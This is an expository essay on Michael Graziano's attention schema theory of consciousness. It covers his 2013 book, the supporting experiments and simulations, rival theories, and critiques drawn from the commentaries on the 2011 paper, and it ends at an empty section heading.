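# Michael Graziano's Consciousness and the Social Brain (2013) and the attention schema theory

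## The book and its argument that awareness is information

In *Consciousness and the Social Brain* (2013), the Princeton neuroscientist Michael Graziano argues that awareness is information. He proposes that a person's awareness of something is a simplified model that the brain builds of its own attention, and that the brain uses the same kind of model to keep track of what other people are aware of.

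Oxford University Press published the book in September 2013. It has 268 pages and two parts of nine chapters each. Graziano sets out the theory in the first part. In the second, he compares it with other theories of consciousness and with findings on particular brain areas, including some from patients with hemispatial neglect, who lose awareness of one side of space after brain damage.

Graziano came to the study of consciousness late. According to Princeton University's *Unpacking the toolkit of human consciousness*, he first studied how the brain monitors the space close to the body through sight, hearing and touch, and proposed that it tracks a kind of bubble around the body to guide movement. He then worked on the motor cortex, which neuroscientists had thought of as a simple map of the body's muscles. He found that stimulating a single spot there could set off a coordinated action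 in which the hand closes into a grip and moves to the mouth as the mouth opens.

Graziano first tried to explain consciousness in a short book for general readers, *God Soul Mind Brain* (2010). He argued that people perceive a model of the world, and that the part of perception that deals with other minds can misfire, so that a child sees a mind in a teddy bear and a believer perceives intention behind the whole of nature. He conjectured that the same machinery creates people's perception of their own consciousness. Graziano later told the university that this had seemed like common sense and that he had not realised it would count as a new theory. Fellow neuroscientists pressed him for a peer-reviewed version, so he wrote *Human consciousness and its relationship to social neuroscience* (Graziano and Kastner, 2011) with his wife, the Princeton psychologist Sabine Kastner. The name "attention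 schema theory" came later, but the 2011 paper already lays out, step by step, the argument that awareness is information.

### What the terms mean

Graziano's argument depends on distinguishing attention, awareness and consciousness. He uses *attention* to mean a mechanical process in which signals in the brain compete, and the winners grow stronger and so have more influence on behaviour. A sudden noise can win by its own strength, or a current aim, such as finding one's keys, can bias the competition from the top down. *Awareness* is the property of being conscious of something, which people claim to have when they say "I am aware of the noise". *Consciousness* includes both awareness and whatever the person is aware of. An *internal model* is a simplified description of an object or event that the brain builds to predict it, run simulations and plan actions.

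When a person looks at a green apple, the visual system computes information about the light coming off it. A researcher with an electrode in V4, a visual area of the cortex, could measure that information directly. But the person also has an experience of greenness, which Graziano and Kastner call "experienceness", and the book sets out to explain this experience. In a 2016 review of *Consciousness and the Social Brain*, the philosopher Jean-Paul Orgeron points out that Graziano sees the mystery in how anyone becomes aware of the green, and no great mystery in how the brain encodes it. Graziano's answer is that the brain adds a second body of information, a description of itself focusing its resources on the apple. Combining this with its description of the apple lets the brain report, "I am aware of the apple".

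### The magician and the trick

The opening chapter, "The magic trick", is available as an excerpt under the title *What Is Consciousness?* (Graziano). It begins at a magic show, where a father asks his small son how the magician can push swords through a lady in a box. The boy says that the magician makes it happen. Graziano thinks nearly every theory of consciousness has this form. Hippocrates traced the mind to the brain and stopped there. Descartes attributed it to a mental substance in the pineal body, and Kant to forms that the mind possesses before all experience. (The history is rough. Descartes's mental substance took up no space, so the "magic fluid" of the excerpt is hardly his, and Kant did not hold that a divine act supplied the forms.)

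Graziano's better example is a modern one, Francis Crick and Christof Koch's 1990 suggestion that consciousness arises when many neurons oscillate in synchrony. Graziano grants that synchrony may help neurons pass on information and hold it for a while, and that it may even be a precondition for consciousness. But he asks of the better-linked information, "Why is it not just information without the add-on of awareness?" Crick and Koch had proposed a process without explaining how it leads to experience.

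The philosopher David Chalmers gave that blank its usual name, the hard problem, in 1995. The problem is to explain why brain processing comes with subjective experience at all, whereas the "easy" problems concern how the brain computes and stores information. Graziano reads "hard" as a polite word for "impossible" and finds "a pinch of defeatism" in the label, since nobody can rule out an explanation before seeing it. He compares the situation to biology before Darwin. Naturalists had long suspected that species change, and Linnaeus had set out the idea of a family tree in 1758, but no one knew how species changed until Darwin described natural selection.

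Graziano also complains that most theorists ignore what consciousness does. He told Nesterak in *Rethinking Consciousness* that the observable fact is that brains insist they are conscious. Someone who equates consciousness with vibrating neurons still hasn't explained how the vibration makes a brain insist on anything. A reader's review, SelfAwarePatterns' *Consciousness and the social brain a review* (2013), names this neglect and the missing step as the two flaws that Graziano means to avoid.

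This charge is too sweeping to apply to the whole field. In *A Theory of Consciousness Worth Attending to* (2014), the neuroscientist Steve Fleming notes that global workspace theory, on which information becomes conscious when it is available across the brain, also starts from what people can report. Daniel Dennett went further in 1991, arguing that once science has explained the reports, nothing is left to explain. Graziano's starting point is therefore less unusual than the excerpt suggests. Fleming thinks the novelty is in the mechanism Graziano proposes to explain the reports.

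### Working backwards from the report

Graziano and Kastner drew the usual picture of the problem as two boxes, one for the brain's information processing and one for consciousness, with an arrow in each direction. Arrow A runs from the processing to consciousness and stands for how a brain produces experience. They think that work on it has led to "much controversy and little insight". Arrow B runs from consciousness back to the processing, and so to speech. They start from arrow B because one of its results can be observed, which is that people talk about being conscious. Fleming compares the method to finding the source of a river by walking up from the mouth, and suspects that it came naturally to Graziano because he had spent much of his career on the motor system.

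Their argument runs as follows.

1. People can report that they are aware. They can report the colour of the apple, and they can also report having an inner experience of the colour.
2. To report that something is present, a brain must first decide that it is present.
3. The brain's decision machinery takes in information and nothing else.
4. So the awareness that people decide they have, and then report, must be information that the brain has computed.

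The step from report to decision relies on experiments about visual motion. When a subject judges which way something on a screen is moving, the visual system generates signals for the different directions, and circuits elsewhere add up those signals until one crosses a threshold and triggers a response. Graziano and Kastner apply this scheme to awareness. In their account, deciding whether awareness of an apple is present differs from deciding whether an apple is present, and it requires separate signals that represent awareness. This is an extrapolation from the motion experiments, and in 2011 nobody had recorded a signal for awareness feeding a decision in the same way.

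Graziano and Kastner are most insistent on the third premise. They write that nobody can feed a decision process ectoplasm, or any emergent property "that transcends information". In the book, Graziano says that a reportable item "can't merely be present in the brain but must be encoded as information" (p. 147, as quoted by Fleming). This does not imply that all information is conscious. Koch objected in a commentary on the paper that the liver is full of information about the blood, and Graziano and Kastner replied that they meant one specific kind of information, which a specific brain system computes.

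### The squirrel and the dragon

Graziano often introduces the theory to audiences with a story about a patient. According to Bernstein's *In Our Heads* (2016), a psychologist friend of Graziano's was treating a man who was certain that he had a real squirrel in his head, with buck teeth and a bushy tail. The man knew that the belief was illogical and claimed no sensory experience of the animal, according to NeuWrite West's *Thinking about Thinking*. In Brain Science Podcast's *Consciousness as Social Perception*, he answers "Not everything can be explained by science" when challenged.

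To explain why a man believes there is a squirrel in his skull, it is more useful to ask how his brain reached that conclusion than how a skull produces squirrels. The answer lies in the information in his brain. Graziano wants scientists to approach consciousness the same way. People are sure that they contain a non-physical inner essence, and he would have scientists ask how a brain comes to describe itself that way. Fleming heard of a similar patient, who believed that a beer can in his skull was picking up radio signals. A scan could show the man that there was no can, but the internal state that encodes the can is real and causes him to talk about it.

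Graziano used the squirrel comparison in his 2012 summer school talk, *Consciousness and the Attention Schema*, and the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad attacked it in the online discussion. Harnad wrote that a person can be wrong about having a squirrel in the head, or even about having a head, but not about feeling something while feeling it, so the missing squirrel is no evidence of a missing feeling. One participant defended Graziano, arguing that everyone would be satisfied if science explained why the man felt that he had a squirrel, and that people raise the standard only when the word "squirrel" is replaced with "consciousness". Another replied that consciousness, unlike a squirrel, is the same thing as the feeling of it.

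That reply identifies the weakness in the analogy, but it also assumes that certainty about one's own experience is more than a conclusion the brain has computed, which Graziano denies. He answered in the same thread that he could not see how an information-processing machine could reach such a conclusion and put it into speech "unless the basis of it IS information". He added that if it were useful for brains to compute that they had a six-fingered Gandalf inside, everyone would "know" that they had one. This is a fair point about how little certainty proves, but it does not answer Harnad's example of a headache, which hurts whether or not the person believes in an inner essence.

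The 2011 paper has an analogy that avoids some of this trouble. It involves a sentence printed in an ordinary book, stating that the book is really a fire-breathing dragon. The sentence is just false information in the book about itself, but a certain kind of reader would puzzle over how one object can be paper on the outside and a dragon within. Graziano and Kastner think introspection is like reading that sentence. People consult the brain's description of itself, find a ghostly essence in it, and wonder how neurons could make one.

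The patient's squirrel does not correspond to anything in his head, whereas the dragon is an inaccurate description of a real object. Graziano needs the dragon example because he thinks the brain is describing something real, its own attention, but getting the details wrong. On its own, the squirrel example makes him sound as if he thinks awareness does not exist, and several people at the summer school understood him that way.

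### Is there anything left to explain?

The argument from report can seem to prove too much. People also report apples, and those reports too rest on decisions that take in only information, yet nobody concludes that apples are information. The brain contains information *about* an apple, which is a separate object. By the same reasoning, the premises show that a brain must contain information about awareness, but not yet that awareness is that information.

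Graziano and Kastner saw the gap in the argument and described the rival account themselves. In that account, consciousness is an emergent property of the brain and is not itself information, but it affects the brain's processing, so neurons come to encode information about it. People then read that information and report that they are conscious. Graziano and Kastner accept this account except for its labels. In their view, the emergent property is attention, and the brain also holds information that represents attention. When people look inward and say that they are aware, they have access to this representation, so they report its features, including its errors where it differs from attention.

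This works if attention is the only thing being represented. A rival who thinks that experience is represented will object that the argument replaces experience with attention and presents the change as relabelling. The reply is in effect an appeal to simplicity. If information about attention is enough to explain everything that people say and believe about their awareness, there is no need to posit a further property. This is a strong argument against a non-physical essence, but a weaker one against the view that experience is itself a physical process in the brain, since such a process could cause reports in the same ordinary way that an apple does.

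Another way out is to call experience an epiphenomenon, a by-product with no effects. In their reply to the commentaries, Graziano and Kastner call this "logically impossible" because people do report being conscious. That is too strong, since a defender can hold that one brain process causes both the report and the experience, so the report would be the same without the experience. This position is uncomfortable because it makes the truth of everything people say about their experience a kind of coincidence, but it isn't contradictory.

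Critics often tell Graziano that he has explained how brains claim to have magic inside them but left out the magic itself. He told Princeton University that ninety percent of the pushback comes from a belief in magic. The 2011 paper is more careful. It asks whether a machine of the kind it describes would feel aware or would only compute the answer "yes", and calls telling the two apart "a difficult, perhaps impossible task". It also suggests why awareness seems like a feeling. The brain's model places awareness inside the body, which links it with touch, temperature and the other bodily senses, so a person who compares them will report a likeness. This too explains what people report, and the paper concedes that it "does not explain conscious experience in its entirety".

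In later statements, Graziano starts from a weaker claim. SelfAwarePatterns' *Graziano's non-mystical approach to consciousness* (2022) quotes a principle from one of his papers: "Information that comes out of a brain must have been in that brain." Almost anyone could accept that, including people who think experience is more than information. Elsewhere Graziano writes that the theory addresses how a machine makes claims, not how it generates experiences or illusions. His case that there is nothing more than information then depends on how well he can explain those claims. He has to show why a brain would compute a description of itself as aware, and how it benefits from a description that is wrong in so many details.

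## The attention schema as a simplified model for controlling attention

Graziano proposes that the description helps a brain control its own attention. He calls it the attention schema, by analogy with the body schema, the brain's constantly updated model of the body's shape, position and movement. *The attention schema theory* (Graziano and Webb, 2015) gives the fullest account of how the mechanism is supposed to work.

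### From competing signals to a model of attention

Graziano and Webb take their account of attention from the biased competition theory, in which signals begin competing in the circuits of the eye. A bright flash biases this competition only briefly and is followed by a short period of suppression, but a goal can bias it from the top down for as long as the task lasts.

Top-down bias has to come from a controller. Graziano borrows the principle from control engineering that a controller of something complicated works better if it has a simple model of that thing, which it can use to track the present state and predict the next one. Experiments on movement suggest that the brain also uses a model of how forces move the arm, although it could learn to move the arm just by trying out muscle forces and repeating the ones that work. To use this model, the brain needs to know where the arm is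 to begin with.

If something nudges a person's hand closer to a cup just before they reach for it, and their body schema doesn't register the change, the motor system picks forces that suit the old, more distant position. The hand travels too far and knocks the cup over. The muscles work properly and the person sees the cup clearly, so the fault is in the body schema. Small errors in the schema are easy to produce. After a few minutes with the left hand under a table, most people find it hard to point to it exactly with the right hand above the table. The schema can even persist after the arm is gone, as Graziano notes of amputees who feel a phantom limb.

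A sudden noise can pull attention off course much as a nudge moves the hand, and a controller that hasn't detected the pull can't correct for it. Graziano and Webb conclude that the brain is "almost certain" to have a model of attention. That conclusion is stronger than the engineering principle supports, because a simple thermostat keeps a room warm without any model of the room. How much a model helps a controller depends on how hard it is to measure the state of what it controls directly.

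### What the model leaves out

A useful model of attention would describe how wide and intense it is, how fast it moves, whether a distractor is reducing it, and how it will affect memory and action. It would not describe the apple a person is attending to, since the visual system already does that. Graziano and Webb think that before anyone can say "I am aware of the apple", the brain has to join a model of the self, a model of the apple, and a model of the attention that connects them. The third model is the attention schema, which supplies the "am aware of". Graziano draws the same distinction between awareness and its contents when colleagues ask why he doesn't propose a general "mind schema" instead. A person can be aware of a colour, a sum or a memory, and only the awareness is common to all three.

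The attention schema doesn't need to represent neurons, synapses or competing signals, just as the body schema doesn't need to represent bones or the proteins in muscle. Without these details, it describes attention as something vaguely inside the head that takes hold of objects and thoughts and makes it possible to act on them. People who consult this model say that their mind has seized on an apple. If asked what the seizing is made of, they say that it has no physical substance, because the model contains nothing about what it is made of. Graziano contrasts this with blood flow in the brain, which changes all the time without anyone having intuitions about it. As far as anyone knows, the brain has no model of its own blood flow for people to consult.

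This explanation has a gap, because a model can leave out a mechanism without denying that one exists. The body schema leaves out muscles, yet people don't conclude that their arms are non-physical. Graziano and Webb's comparison with colour partly answers this objection. The brain also simplifies a complicated spectrum of light into colour, but a patch of colour has a place, a brightness and often a sharp edge. Attention has no visible surface, so a simplified model of it has nothing tangible to include. This helps explain why awareness seems vague and bodiless, but it explains less well why awareness seems *felt*. A controller needs information about where attention is and how strong it is, and a feeling would add no obvious benefit.

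### Attention without awareness

Attention and awareness usually go together, but they can separate. In a well-known experiment, people attending to a basketball in a video failed to notice someone in a gorilla suit walking across the court. Some researchers have concluded that attention and awareness are the same thing. However, in a patient with blindsight, who denied seeing anything in part of the visual field, directing attention into that area improved performance there. In healthy people, a shape can draw attention even when it appears too briefly for them to report seeing it.

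Graziano and Webb explain these cases as errors in the model. The brain attends to the shape, but the attention schema doesn't register it, so the person has no basis for reporting awareness. Most of the known cases involve dim or masked stimuli, where a model that relies on quick, partial information would be likely to fail. The reverse error, awareness without attention, could happen if the schema became linked to something unattended. Graziano and Webb don't rule this out, but they think it unlikely, because the brain may need attention to make that link and a weak signal would seldom reach speech anyway. Since the theory can accommodate both errors, neither gives it much support. Its more useful prediction is that attention without awareness should be badly controlled.

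Two older studies fit this prediction. In McCormick's 1997 experiment, a cue on one side of the screen meant that the target would probably appear on the other side. People could move their attention away from the cue when they saw it, but their attention stayed on the cue's side when they didn't. In 2006, Tsushima and colleagues had people identify letters in the centre of a screen while dots moved at the edge. The dots interfered most with the task when their motion was too faint to notice.

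McCormick's task may have been unusually demanding, however. *A Cue from the Unconscious* (2012) points out that a cue at the side drew the subjects' attention, and they had to overcome this before they could shift it elsewhere. Earlier work with masked arrows in the centre of the screen had given preliminary evidence that unseen cues can direct attention when nothing else has already captured it. Arrows may do this by reflex because people are so practised at following them. If unseen cues without a learned meaning can do it too, some goal-directed control is possible without awareness, and proponents of the theory can claim only that awareness improves control.

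### Testing control without awareness

Webb, Kean and Graziano reported the main behavioural test in *Effects of Awareness on the Control of Attention* (2016). They based their predictions on how the brain controls the arm. When the brain lacks a good model of the arm, the arm wobbles, is slow to leave a position it shouldn't be in, and gives way more easily when pushed. Attention to a stimulus should show the same three faults when the person is unaware of the stimulus.

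In the first experiment, 75 people looked at the centre of a screen while a white spot flashed for about 50 milliseconds on the left or right, or not at all. A ring then appeared on each side to mask the spot. People reported seeing the spot on 30% of trials when the rings came immediately and on 80% when they came 50 milliseconds later. A slightly tilted line then appeared in one of the rings, and people pressed a key to show which way it leaned. Webb and colleagues measured attention by how much faster people responded when the line was on the same side as the spot. They tested five delays between spot and line, from 165 to 590 milliseconds, with a separate group of 15 people for each.

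Attention to the spot stayed roughly level across the delays when participants were aware of it, but rose and fell sharply when they were not. At 270 milliseconds, the unseen spot drew more attention than the seen one. The difference between the patterns was statistically significant (p = 0.02, meaning that chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about once in fifty experiments).

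The second experiment tested 75 new people and didn't ask whether they had seen the spot, which made the spot irrelevant to them. Attention normally leaves an irrelevant flash and then briefly avoids the place where it appeared, an effect called inhibition of return. This avoidance appeared at 485 milliseconds when the timing allowed people to see the spot, but when the timing hid the spot, attention faded to zero without turning into avoidance. The third experiment tested 26 people with a single faint pixel at two levels of contrast. Contrast affected attention more when people were sure they hadn't seen the pixel than when they were sure they had (p = 0.03).

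All three predictions held, though the statistical evidence for each is modest. Each person was also tested at only one delay, so the "wobble" is a comparison between groups and doesn't track anyone's attention over time. Webb and colleagues say that the results don't prove the theory, and they consider the rival explanation that people who are aware of something can simply decide how much attention to give it. They reply that inhibition of return is automatic, and that the third experiment measured attention within 50 milliseconds, too soon for a decision. But the short interval is also a problem for their own account, because the attention schema is supposed to help with top-down control, and 50 milliseconds leaves very little time for that.

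Another worry is that a seen stimulus usually leaves a stronger signal in the brain, which could explain the differences without an attention schema. Webb and colleagues argue that signal strength can't fully explain them, because the unseen spot sometimes drew more attention. In *Towards full-stack functionalist theories of consciousness*, Thorat and Chopra (2026) reviewed experiments that try to separate awareness from signal strength. They found that awareness is most clearly linked to the control of attention, which is encouraging for Graziano. But they also explain that a reversal like the one at 270 milliseconds isn't conclusive, because a stronger signal might switch on a control process and produce awareness at the same time, without awareness being part of the control.

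According to *The attention schema theory in a neural network agent* (Wilterson and Graziano, 2021), the behavioural evidence shows that people unaware of a stimulus can't shift attention to one side of it, even when the shift would help them with the task.

### Agents with and without a schema

A programmer can leave the attention schema out of an artificial agent, which is impossible to do with a person. Wilterson and Graziano trained a small neural network to play a game of catch. A ball falls down a ten-by-ten-pixel grid in ten steps, changing direction at an unpredictable point, and the agent moves a paddle to catch it. Random noise fills the grid except inside a three-by-three window that the agent can move. This window is the agent's attention. A second grid, which shows only where the window is, serves as the attention schema.

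After 150,000 training games, the agent scored about 3.5 out of a possible 5 for keeping its window on the ball. An agent trained with the second grid switched off scored only about 0.4. Switching the grid off after training also caused a large drop in the score. In principle, the agent could have done without the grid, because the window's position is visible as a clear patch in a noisy picture. Wilterson and Graziano accept that a larger network or more training might have closed the gap.

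They had also given the agent its schema ready-made. In *Computational characterization of the role of an attention schema*, Piefke, Doerig and colleagues (2024) asked whether an agent would develop one by itself. In their version of the game, the second grid contained a black square that the agent could move independently of its window. An agent trained with the square scored 3.74 out of 4 for tracking the ball, whereas one trained without it scored −0.39. From the square alone, a separate network could work out the window's exact position 61% of the time, compared with 40% when the square moved at random and 1.6% by guessing.

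The square didn't copy the window's movements, and an agent with an exact copy did no better. This fits Graziano's view that a rough model can be useful. The square helped most at intermediate levels of noise. When every pixel outside the window was black, the window was easy to find and the agent hardly needed the square. This supports the doubt about whether control always requires a model. Piefke and colleagues had also removed the agent's memory of earlier frames, so the square may have helped partly by carrying information from one step to the next.

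Later work has moved to transformers, the type of network behind modern chatbots. In *Testing Components of the Attention Schema Theory in Artificial Neural Networks*, Farrell, Ziman and Graziano (2024) trained some networks to predict their own attention while sorting pictures. These networks became better at telling another network's real attention patterns from scrambled ones, and their own patterns became easier for other networks to recognise. They also did better at a joint painting task. A control experiment suggested that this wasn't just because the networks were more complex. *Attention Schema-based Attention Control (ASAC)* (2025) describes an engineering method that adds a schema to transformers to manage their attention.

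These simulations show that a model of attention can help a system control attention, at least when its attention is hard to track. They provide much less evidence about awareness. Wilterson and Graziano answer "yes and no" to whether their agent is conscious. They imagine putting its information into words: there is something besides the ball and the paddle, this thing moves, and good things happen when it covers the ball. They think this resembles the way people describe consciousness. But the agent's schema was an accurate map of its window, while Graziano explains people's belief in an inner essence by what their schema leaves out or gets wrong. The game doesn't test that part of the theory, and the agent makes no claims about itself that would need explaining. Thorat, who also worked on the Piefke study, writes with Chopra that links between awareness and particular functions "constrain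 rather than explain consciousness".

### How the theory differs from its rivals

According to higher-order thought theory, a person is conscious of an apple if the brain forms a further thought about it. Graziano's theory also adds a second layer, but that layer represents the act of attending to the apple. Graziano and Kastner distinguished their proposal from metacognition, or "thinking about thinking", because they saw awareness as more like a perception, which the brain computes involuntarily and keeps up to date. Fleming reads the book as making a similar distinction, which he disputes. Graziano has since moved closer to the rival view, accepting in *Illusionism Big and Small* (2024) that his theory is a form of higher-order thought theory, as long as the "thought" is not taken to be explicit or voluntary.

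Graziano disagrees with global workspace theory about what the brain shares. A brain could make everything it has computed about an apple available to all its systems and still contain no information about being aware of the apple, in which case it would have no basis for reporting awareness. He makes the same objection to integrated information theory, which identifies consciousness with the integration of information in a system. His own theory also requires integration, to join information about the self, the apple and the self's attention to the apple. But integrating visual signals doesn't by itself produce colour, which the visual system has to compute, and Graziano thinks the brain has to compute awareness too.

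In *Speculations on the Evolution of Awareness* (2014), Graziano presents the attention schema as compatible with both global workspace theory and integrated information theory, and places it "at the heart of the global workspace". The schema fits well with global workspace theory, since the workspace can hold a model of attention along with everything else, but less well with integrated information theory, which allows a system to be conscious without representing its own attention.

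### The evolutionary timeline

The book opens with a speculative timeline. Hydras, which have a simple net of nerves and don't selectively strengthen signals, evolved about 550 million years ago. Animals that do strengthen selected signals diverged from one another about 530 million years ago, and animals with sophisticated top-down control of attention did so about 350 million years ago. Primates appeared about 65 million years ago, hominids about 6 million and *Homo sapiens* about 200,000. In this timeline, brains at some point began to model their attention, and later they used the model for other purposes, including understanding other animals and people.

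Graziano explains the early dates in the 2014 paper. The eye of the horseshoe crab sharpens the borders between light and dark, and flies, birds and primates also boost some visual signals over others. He infers that their common ancestor did so too, between 550 and 500 million years ago. Birds and mammals both have well-developed top-down control, and he puts their common ancestor at about 350 million years ago. This assumes that each ability evolved only once, although birds and mammals could have developed top-down control separately. Graziano concedes that nobody has systematically compared top-down control across the animal kingdom. The timeline has no date for the attention schema itself, which he infers from the need to control attention.

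The timeline puts the control of attention before social life, whereas the 2011 paper had derived awareness from social perception. Graziano and Kastner described a man, Abel, watching another man, Bill, look at a coffee cup. Abel's brain builds a simple model of Bill's attention, in which awareness comes from Bill and is directed at the cup. They asked the reader to imagine that Abel and Bill are the same person. The machinery that had produced "Bill is aware of the cup" now produces "I am aware of the cup". On this account, people have awareness because they apply their machinery for understanding others to themselves.

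In the book's timeline, consciousness "emerged first with a specific function related to the control of attention" and only later took on a social role. This order may not be equally clear throughout the book, since Fleming concluded from it that modelling one's own attention had "possibly evolved from" modelling other people's. In 2014, Graziano said it was difficult to guess when the social use began. He suggested that it expanded greatly with the primates, but allowed that cats, dogs and even birds might attribute awareness to others.

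Which function of awareness evolved first affects which animals could be aware and what evidence would count. If awareness began as a way of controlling attention, a solitary animal could have it, and experiments on attention like those of Webb and colleagues are the right kind of evidence. If it began as social perception, a solitary animal would have little reason to evolve it, and the best evidence would come from studying how people perceive other minds and which brain areas they use.

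## Awareness of other minds and the evidence from the brain

In Graziano and Kastner's example, Abel watches Bill look at a cup. Abel can't observe the signals competing in Bill's brain, so he has to work out what Bill is attending to from Bill's gaze, expression, posture and any sounds he makes.

The model that Abel's brain builds from these clues is physically inaccurate. Light travels from the cup to Bill's eyes, but in the model something goes out from Bill towards the cup. The model is still useful, because what people do next depends mainly on what they are attending to.

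In *Attributing Awareness to Others*, Graziano (2019) imagines a machine that must predict what a man will do when he enters a room. The room contains a brightly lit doughnut on a table, a puddle on the floor in front of it, and a phone on a dim shelf in the corner. Graziano gives the machine a list of everything the man could do with each object, along with the man's beliefs, desires and goals. If the man hasn't eaten for ten hours, the machine can rate the doughnut as a likely target. But it can't predict whether he will step in the puddle without an estimate of whether he has noticed it.

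Graziano concludes that the machine would benefit from attributing some form of awareness to the man. The example is a good argument for modelling other people's attention, but a weaker one for modelling it *as awareness*, because the machine might predict the man's behaviour just as well from a plain list of what he has noticed and how strongly he has noticed each item.

When Abel and Bill are the same person, the model is more detailed, because people have more complete and continuous information about themselves than about anyone else.

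Abel can conclude that Bill is aware of the cup without having Bill's experience of it. If the machinery that produces this conclusion also accounts for Abel's own experience, it is unclear why he has an experience only when the conclusion is about himself.

Graziano and Kastner consider the feeling of being stared at from behind an unusually pure perception of someone else's awareness, because there is no face or voice to interpret. The awareness seems to come from behind and land on the person, who may feel it on the back of the neck. This fits their suggestion that awareness seems like a feeling because the brain places it inside the body. Here the target of the awareness is inside the body, whereas when Abel is aware of the cup, the source is.

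But a location inside the body can't be enough. In his commentary on the 2011 paper, Koch pointed out that about 100 million neurons in the gut monitor the acidity of its contents, but people can't report the result.

Graziano extends the idea to things without minds. He often opens lectures with a ventriloquist act starring Kevin, an orangutan puppet who tells off-colour jokes. The audience knows who is talking but still gets the impression that Kevin is aware of his surroundings. Graziano notes that people have also attributed awareness to plants, rocks, rivers and the whole universe, and he explains belief in ghosts and gods the same way. Princeton University goes too far in calling the puppet's consciousness "every bit as real" as that of the people laughing at him. By Graziano and Kastner's criterion, an animal is aware if it models its own attention, and Kevin has no such model. A computer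 could meet this criterion, and Bernstein reports Graziano's estimate that a talented, well-funded team could build a conscious one in about a decade. It would need attention, a model of attention in itself and others, and a way to link that model to information about itself and them.

### The brain areas

If the same machinery models awareness in oneself and in others, the brain areas that people use to understand other minds should also be involved in their own awareness. Graziano and Kastner emphasise two neighbouring areas, mainly on the right side of the brain: the temporoparietal junction (TPJ), where the temporal and parietal lobes meet, and the superior temporal sulcus (STS), a groove in the temporal lobe.

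There is good evidence that the superior temporal sulcus (STS) and the temporoparietal junction (TPJ) both have a social role. Some neurons in the STS respond to the direction of another's gaze, and the area is active when people watch simple shapes move in ways that look intentional. The TPJ is active when people work out what someone else believes, and damage there can impair this ability. *Modulating functional and dysfunctional mentalizing by transcranial magnetic stimulation* reviews experiments that disrupted the area with magnetic pulses. In one, by Costa and colleagues, pulses over the right TPJ made people worse at answering questions about false beliefs and social blunders.

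Graziano and Kastner suggest that the TPJ and STS compute awareness, the visual cortex represents the apple, and the brain binds the two together. They also try to accommodate the rival view that people understand others by simulating them. This view draws on mirror neurons, which fire both when a monkey grasps something and when it sees someone else do so. Simulation alone wouldn't determine which state to simulate, or whether the result belonged to oneself or to someone else. In their scheme, the TPJ and STS provide this information and the simulation fills in the details.

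The journal published ten commentaries with the 2011 paper, followed by a reply. The commentaries address the paper, not the book that builds on it. In one of them, the neuroscientist Marco Iacoboni warned that researchers had linked the TPJ to many different tasks and that its boundaries were poorly defined. This makes any activity there hard to interpret.

### Neglect

Graziano and Kastner consider neglect their strongest evidence. A patient with neglect who draws a clock may squeeze all the numbers into the right half and see nothing wrong with it. In 1986, Vallar and Perani reported that severe neglect occurs most often after damage to the right TPJ. In 2001, Karnath and colleagues found that the right STS was the most common site of damage in patients who had neglect without basic blindness.

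Other researchers put the critical damage in the posterior parietal lobe, which helps control attention. Graziano and Kastner think the disagreement arises partly because researchers use different tests. In one test, patients cross out short lines scattered over a page, and miss the ones they are unaware of. In another, they mark the middle of a long line. They know the line is there, so a mistake reveals a bias to one side rather than a lack of awareness. Damage to the STS was associated with neglect on the crossing-out test. Graziano and Kastner therefore predict two kinds of neglect, one from damage to the brain's control of attention and the other from damage to its model of attention. This could be right, but the crossing-out test can't establish it, because a patient who can't attend to the left side of the page will miss the lines there too.

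The philosophers Peter Carruthers and Vincent Picciuto liked the theory but thought neglect was the wrong evidence for it. They argued that a patient who had lost only the model of attention would still attend normally, so visual information would still reach the systems that control action and speech. The patient should be able to cross out all the lines and quickly say whether a line was present. The patient should instead lose the ability to tell how things are from how they seem. Carruthers and Picciuto thought it more likely that strokes near the TPJ also damage attention itself.

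Graziano and Kastner replied that this treats awareness as a by-product with no effects on behaviour. They argued that attention and awareness strengthen each other, like two facing mirrors, so losing awareness would cripple behaviour as well.

The first part of the reply is unfair, since Carruthers and Picciuto did predict effects on behaviour, though different ones. The second part could be true, but Graziano and Kastner gave no measurement of how strongly awareness supports attention. Their own argument also counts against them. They had insisted that deciding whether an apple is present differs from deciding whether *awareness* of one is present, so a patient who had lost only the second kind of information should still be able to report the apple.

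They did offer a sharper prediction at the end of the reply. A patient who is unaware of the left side of space should also have trouble perceiving that someone else is attending to that side. Ordinary damage to attention wouldn't obviously cause this problem, although a patient who misses things on the left might also miss the clues that another person is attending to them.

### Attention and out-of-body experiences

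The theory also predicts activity in the TPJ and STS when a person's own attention shifts, because the brain has to update its model of attention. Brain scans show activity there, mostly on the right, when something unexpected happens or appears in an unexpected place. Many researchers take this to mean that the area helps redirect attention, which would make it part of the machinery of attention rather than a model of it. The scans are consistent with both interpretations.

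Another possibility is that two separate areas lie side by side. Scholz, Triantafyllou and colleagues (2009), in *Distinct Regions of Right Temporo-Parietal Junction Are Selective for Theory of Mind*, looked for them with high-resolution scans, since earlier scans might have blurred neighbouring areas together. The two kinds of task activated overlapping areas with separate peaks. Graziano and Kastner answered that the cortex tends to place related functions near each other, so even if the areas are separate, their closeness needs explaining. This is reasonable, but it falls back on a weaker claim. The theory says that the same machinery handles one's own awareness and other people's, and two neighbouring areas are much weaker evidence for that than a single shared area would be.

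Their third line of evidence is the out-of-body experience. In 2002, Olaf Blanke and colleagues electrically stimulated the right TPJ of a patient who was awake. As *Tool-use* describes it, she seemed to see her body from outside, and her arms and legs seemed to change shape. Other researchers have since shifted healthy people's sense of where they are by using virtual reality to manipulate what they see and feel. Graziano and Kastner infer that the brain computes a location for awareness and can get it wrong. They ask why awareness would seem to have a location if it simply emerged from the activity of neurons.

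The stimulation result comes from a single patient, and the apparent changes in her limbs suggest that her brain's model of her body was disturbed. A person whose brain misjudges where the body is, or where the eyes are looking from, might well report floating above the bed even if the brain had no separate model of awareness.

Blanke preferred an explanation of this kind. In a commentary with Michiel van Elk, he distinguished where people feel they are from the perspective from which they perceive the world, and noted that the two can differ. They argued that the brain builds its basic sense of self by combining sight, touch and balance. Infants show signs of this in their first months, but children do not begin to reason about other people's beliefs until about age four. (Orgeron's review of the book also raises a problem about young children.) Blanke and van Elk also attributed the feeling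 of a presence behind one's back to bodily signals. When stimulation made a patient feel such a presence, its position and posture depended on the patient's own.

Graziano and Kastner agreed with most of this, but replied that a model of the body isn't enough for awareness without a model of attention. That restates their theory but doesn't address which comes first in development. Their reply to another commentator, David Leopold, would have been a better answer here. They told him that awareness requires only a model of attention, which is much less demanding than understanding false beliefs, and that many animals may have such a model. Infants might have one too. This weakens the argument from age, but it also makes studies of how people reason about beliefs less direct evidence for the theory.

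### Other objections from the commentaries

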